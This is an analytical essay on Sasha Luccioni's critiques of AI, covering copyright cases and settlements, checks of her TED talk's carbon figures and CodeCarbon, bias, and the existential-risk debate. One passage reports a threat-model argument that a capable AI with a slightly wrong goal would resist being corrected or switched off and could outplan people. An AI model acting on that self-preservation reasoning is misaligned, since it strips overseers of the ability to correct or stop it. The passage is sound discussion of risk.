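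Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, sees the ruling as a warning for chatbot makers. Writers are divided. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court did fair use a disservice. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, pointed out before the decision that Ross's tool did not generate text and competed more directly with its source than a chatbot usually does, so the ruling may not reach far. It should help news publishers more than novelists, because people ask chatbots for the news instead of visiting a newspaper's site, but few ask for a summary of a novel instead of reading it.

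News publishers may soon find out whether training AI on their work is fair use. The New York Times, the Authors Guild and others are suing OpenAI and Microsoft in a combined case in Manhattan, and both sides have asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide this without a trial. On 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups. The US government has told him that training on copyrighted text should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*.

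### Who gets paid?

The largest payment so far came from *Bartz*, which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. A new judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) gives the owners of 482,460 books about $3,000 per book. That is four times the usual minimum award of $750, but a fiftieth of the maximum for wilful infringement. Owners had claimed 91.3% of the books by April.

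Only books registered in time with the US Copyright Office qualified, which shut out many authors whose work Anthropic had downloaded. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) adds that authors must usually split the money equally with their publisher if the contract is still in force. Bloomsbury, with 14,087 titles on the list, stands to receive about $21 million. Three appeals followed in August, two from law firms over fees and one from an author who objected to the exclusions and the size of the payments. The author's appeal could delay them.

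The $3,000 compensates authors for piracy, not for training. Under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic could have bought one copy of each book, scanned it and trained on it, and the author would have earned an ordinary royalty of perhaps a dollar or two. The settlement covers only past copying, so authors can still sue over what Claude produces and over anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025. Licences like Universal's are better evidence of what training is worth, but they favour owners of large catalogues, because developers have more reason to negotiate with them. An illustrator with a few hundred pictures online lacks that bargaining power and would probably need a collective licence or a levy to be paid at all.

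On Maui in August 2026, more than three years after the op-ed, Luccioni told Maui News, "Let's be real: AI isn't making art." She said it was "just remixing human creativity scraped off the web without permission or pay". She is right that most scraped work was used without permission and that most of it went unpaid, though the *Bartz* settlement and the music licences are now large exceptions. "Remixing" is less accurate, since an image generator can draw scenes that nobody has painted. Whether the result is art matters less than she implies, because an illustrator who loses a commission to a generator loses the same money either way.

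She also criticised companies for slicing the spines off old books, because loose pages are "dirt cheap" to scan. Destroying a rare book is a real loss, but it is not a copyright problem if the book is out of copyright. After it stopped relying on pirated copies, Anthropic bought newer books and cut them up to scan, and Alsup held that this was lawful.

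## How did the TED talk develop the case, and does it answer worries about existential risk?

Luccioni made the case to a much larger audience in a TED talk, *AI Is Dangerous, but Not for the Reasons You Think*, released on 6 November 2023, seven months after the op-ed. According to Turing Post, a newsletter about AI, the op-ed is on the list of further reading that she shared with the talk.

Luccioni kept the argument about energy and ever-larger models. She also spent a large part of the talk on bias, and she contrasted all these harms with existential risk from AI, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or an irreversible loss of humanity's prospects. Marketplace's summary of the op-ed mentions neither bias nor existential risk.

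Luccioni opens the talk with an email from a stranger, who told her that her work was going to end humanity. She replied that she did not know what would happen in 10 or 20 years, "and nobody really does", but that some "pretty nasty things" were going on already. She named three problems and offered a tool for each. AI models contribute to climate change, developers train them on art and books without the creators' consent, and use of the models can discriminate against entire communities.

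### Do the talk's figures hold up?

The figures in Luccioni's TED talk are mostly accurate, though two of her comparisons are misleading. She said that training the language model BLOOM emitted 25 tons of carbon dioxide, which matches her study's figure for the final training run alone. She compared the energy used to what 30 homes use in a year, but the same electricity would supply about 40 average American homes.

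She also compared the emissions to driving a car five times around the planet, but a typical car would emit that much in about half the distance. *Power Hungry Processing*, her study of the energy that models use to answer requests, uses an official American rate of about 390 grams per mile. At that rate, a car would emit 25 tonnes over about 64,000 miles, or about two and a half trips around the equator.

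Her claim that GPT-3 emitted 20 times more carbon than BLOOM also matches her study, though she did not tell the audience that most of the gap came from training BLOOM on France's nuclear electricity.

Luccioni's weakest comparison is her claim that swapping a small, efficient model for a large one raises emissions 14 times for the same job, such as telling a knock-knock joke. The number appears to come from a test in which she and colleagues had models judge whether a text was positive or negative. The large model emitted 14.6 times as much as the small one, but the small one could only sort texts into categories, so it could not have told a joke. Summarising is closer to joke-telling because the model has to write something. On that task, specialised models emitted 4 to 10 grams per 1,000 requests and general ones 20 to 30, a difference the team attributed mostly to the general models'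 size. On one set of science questions, the gap was more than thirtyfold. Fourteen times is a fair example of how much a bad choice of model can raise emissions, but the increase varies by task.

The last figure in Luccioni's talk was that language models had grown 2,000-fold in five years, while Marketplace's account of the op-ed implies roughly 5,000-fold. The talk's figure is more cautious, but both are defensible because the growth depends on which version of BERT is the starting point. AlgorithmWatch's *PaLM* (2023) puts PaLM at 540 billion parameters, about 4,900 times as many as the smaller version of BERT and 1,600 times as many as the larger.

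### Tools as the remedy

CodeCarbon, which Luccioni helped create, runs in the background while a computer trains or uses a model. At short intervals, it uses the chip manufacturers' software to read how much power the processors are drawing, then multiplies that by the time elapsed. It adds up the results to get the total energy used and converts that into emissions based on the local grid. With such a tool, she said, people could choose a more sustainable model or run it on renewable energy.

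Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, checked CodeCarbon against a cheap power meter plugged in between a workstation and the wall socket while 50 models, the largest with 23 billion parameters, sorted images or answered questions. CodeCarbon's estimates followed the general pattern of actual consumption but were always too low, with errors of up to 40%. The software does not measure what the power supply, cooling and other parts consume. Luccioni's team used CodeCarbon for *Power Hungry Processing*, so the paper's absolute figures are probably low too. The ratios between models are more reliable, provided the shortfall was similar for each model.

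An error of that size matters little to someone choosing between two models when one uses ten times the energy of the other. The program had nearly 2 million downloads by September 2025, and *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) used it to measure AI agents that look for security flaws in code and analyse software logs. CodeCarbon's more serious limit is that it has to run on the same machine as the model. Someone who uses ChatGPT cannot install it on OpenAI's servers, so they still depend on whatever OpenAI discloses.

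She pointed out that anyone who wants to sue needs proof, and recommended that artists use "Have I Been Trained?", a search tool from Spawning.ai, an organisation founded by artists. When she searched for herself in LAION-5B, a huge collection of images and text, the first two pictures were of her and the rest were probably of other women called Sasha. An artist who finds a picture this way has shown only that it is in the dataset, and must still show that a particular company used that dataset.

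Her example of discrimination was Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when police wrongly accused her of carjacking after a facial recognition system misidentified her. Video Highlight's *AI Is Dangerous, but Not for the Reasons You Think*, a summary of the talk, reports Luccioni's point that common facial recognition systems work much worse for women of colour than for white men. She then presented the Stable Bias Explorer, which displays the pictures that image generators produce for different professions. Most of the pictures for "scientist" show white men.

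Woodruff's is the easiest harm in the talk to grasp, because it happened to a particular person and nobody disputes that it was wrong. But the tool does not fit the case, because the explorer examines image generators and the police had used facial recognition, a different and older technology. A rule against arresting anyone on the basis of a computer match would have helped Woodruff more than any display of biased pictures. Luccioni did hope that such tools would help legislators write rules.

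### The argument against focusing on existential risk

Luccioni had made the contrast with existential risk before. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess*, Luccioni called the letter "essentially misdirection". She thought it drew attention to hypothetical harms and proposed a vague, ineffective remedy. She wanted companies to reveal more about their models' training data and capabilities, and she wanted laws on where and when people may use the models.

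This was a little unfair to the signatories. They also warned of misinformation and mass automation of jobs, as Fortune (2023) reported, and they asked for safety rules that outside experts would audit. Bengio defended the pause as a way to give governments time to understand and check the systems. Timnit Gebru, a prominent researcher on AI's social harms, made the better complaint that the signatories wanted to pause anything more powerful than GPT-4 but left out many of the concerns about GPT-4 itself.

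Luccioni's comments in 2023 amount to roughly this argument:

1. AI is already doing serious harm.
2. Nobody knows whether AI will one day threaten humanity.
3. Attention to the distant threat draws effort away from the present harms.
4. Therefore people should concentrate on the present harms instead.

The claims about present harm and uncertainty are both true, but the second supports the conclusion less than it seems to. TED's description of the talk begins "AI won't kill us all". That is a stronger claim than Luccioni made, and she couldn't know it was true if nobody knows the future.

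She explained her distrust of forecasts on a podcast recorded a week before TED released the talk (Bender and Hanna (2023), in *The Murky Climate and Environmental Impact of Large Language Models*). Discussing a paper in which Google researchers predicted that the carbon footprint of training AI would level off and then shrink, she said predictions are very hard to argue with because nobody can prove them either way. That is a good reason to ask what a forecast is based on, but not to ignore forecasts altogether, because climate policy depends on them. A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted today does most of its damage over the coming decades, and we know about that damage only from projections. Those projections are based on well-tested physics, though, while arguments about AI and extinction have much weaker support.

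There are arguments behind the worries about existential risk, however. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, describe two main routes to disaster. One is accident or misuse, such as someone using AI to design a lethal pathogen. The other starts from the difficulty of stating exactly what we want an AI system to do. If its goal is slightly wrong, people will want to correct it or switch it off. But a system can't achieve any goal once it is switched off, so a capable enough system would have reason to resist. If it were also far better than people at planning and persuasion, they might not be able to regain control.

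The philosopher Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. If there were a one in a thousand chance that AI would kill all of the roughly 8 billion people alive, the expected loss would be 8 million lives. Price compares this with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers who had warned them about its seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of one catastrophe in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the real risk at about one in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests a standard at least as strict as that of commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. The burden of proof therefore falls on those who want to dismiss the danger.

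One objection is that this reasoning would let anyone halt anything by describing a large enough catastrophe. Price accepts that this would be a problem if the probabilities were tiny, but says the ones experts give for AI are not. In one survey of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5%. Such estimates are informed guesses, and knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone an expert in predicting its effects. But the estimates would have to be thousands of times too high for the danger to be negligible, and saying that "nobody really does" know cannot show that they are.

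Price's principle does not imply any particular response to the risk. A six-month pause could be a bad response to a real danger, so Luccioni's complaint that the proposal was vague and ineffective still stands.

### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

Luccioni's argument depends most on her claim that worrying about existential risk distracts from AI's current harms. If people can work on both, her examples justify doing more about bias and emissions but not doing less to prevent extinction.

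Swoboda and colleagues look at several ways talk of existential risk might crowd out present problems. One is by feeding hype and investment. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that fear of extinction caused this. The simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success both attracted the money and alarmed people. They are not neutral, since co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter, but their point about ChatGPT is sound.

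*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) also offers direct evidence about public opinion. It reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated the dangers.

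The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, and in the first experiment they slightly increased it. The best evidence for distraction comes from the second experiment, in which the headlines lowered the perceived impact of present harms by 0.42 points out of ten. That result was of borderline statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and the effect disappeared in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause the present harms than the existential ones.

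This is good evidence against a simple version of the worry, in which a frightening headline makes readers forget everything else. It is of little help with the version that matters most for policy, which is that extinction takes more than its share of limited resources. Survey respondents can rate two dangers highly, but governments have limited staff and newspapers have limited space. Testing this version would mean looking at budgets, laws and research grants. The experiments also measured opinions straight after a single reading, not after years of coverage.

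Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They report that campaigns about extinction have not mobilised the public for long, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, warnings of extinction are unlikely to draw much public attention away from the harms Luccioni discusses, and people who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms too.

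Luccioni herself gave an example of how worry about catastrophic risk could help efforts to address AI's environmental costs rather than distract from them. On the podcast she speculated that panic about such risk, together with the tension around Taiwan, might lead to more chip factories in the United States, where state laws would force manufacturers to disclose environmental data that they could keep secret abroad.

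### Where measurement serves both concerns

In the talk, Luccioni hoped that better tracking and disclosure would make future models more trustworthy and sustainable, and "maybe less likely to kill us, if that's what you're into". She was joking, but the remark is partly right, because the information needed to estimate a model's training emissions includes how many chips ran and for how long. The same information gives the amount of computation, which regulators use as a rough warning of dangerous abilities. Training BLOOM took 1.08 million chip-hours, or about 4 × 10²³ operations if each chip performed roughly 100 trillion useful operations per second. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations, about 25 times BLOOM's total.

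The pause would also have served both concerns, since a lab that is not training a larger model is not using electricity for it. But measuring a model's electricity use doesn't show whether it would help someone make a pathogen, so developers and governments need separate tests for that. Moving a dangerous model to a data centre that runs on wind power reduces its emissions but doesn't make it safer.

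### From public tools to paying clients

Luccioni had left Hugging Face by May 2026, when she and Gamazaychikov launched Sustainable AI Group in Montreal. She became its chief scientific officer. The same week, Mila (2026), the AI institute that Bengio founded and Luccioni joined in 2019, announced a partnership with the firm.

The firm applies the remedy from the talk commercially. In *This leading researcher wants to make the AI boom more sustainable*, Hemmadi (2026) gives the example of a client that might ask it to measure the carbon footprint of the software that transcribes its meetings. The firm would design a test covering different models and lengths of recording, then compare the cost and accuracy of open-source alternatives. Luccioni's example was a brand that wants to know whether the comments on its website are favourable. She said the brand does not need a leading model for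 that and could run a small one on its own hardware for almost nothing. The "14 times" figure in her talk refers to this kind of task.

In 2023 Luccioni called for disclosure and legislation, but in 2026 she told Goldman she had become more convinced that customer demand, rather than criticism alone, might be the strongest way to change the industry. She said the market currently "doesn't distinguish between green and not green".

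Luccioni is probably right that a large customer can get answers from an AI company that an outside researcher cannot. The approach should work best where the more efficient model is also cheaper, because the client then saves money by choosing it. It will be harder where clean electricity costs extra and only the climate benefits. The firm also plans to release its findings with the client's approval, so some unflattering results may stay private, which is awkward for a researcher who has spent years asking companies to be open. And choosing AI with a smaller carbon footprint does not help the artists whose work is in LAION-5B or the next person in Woodruff's position. The laws Luccioni called for earlier, on where and when people may use these systems, are still the better remedy for them.
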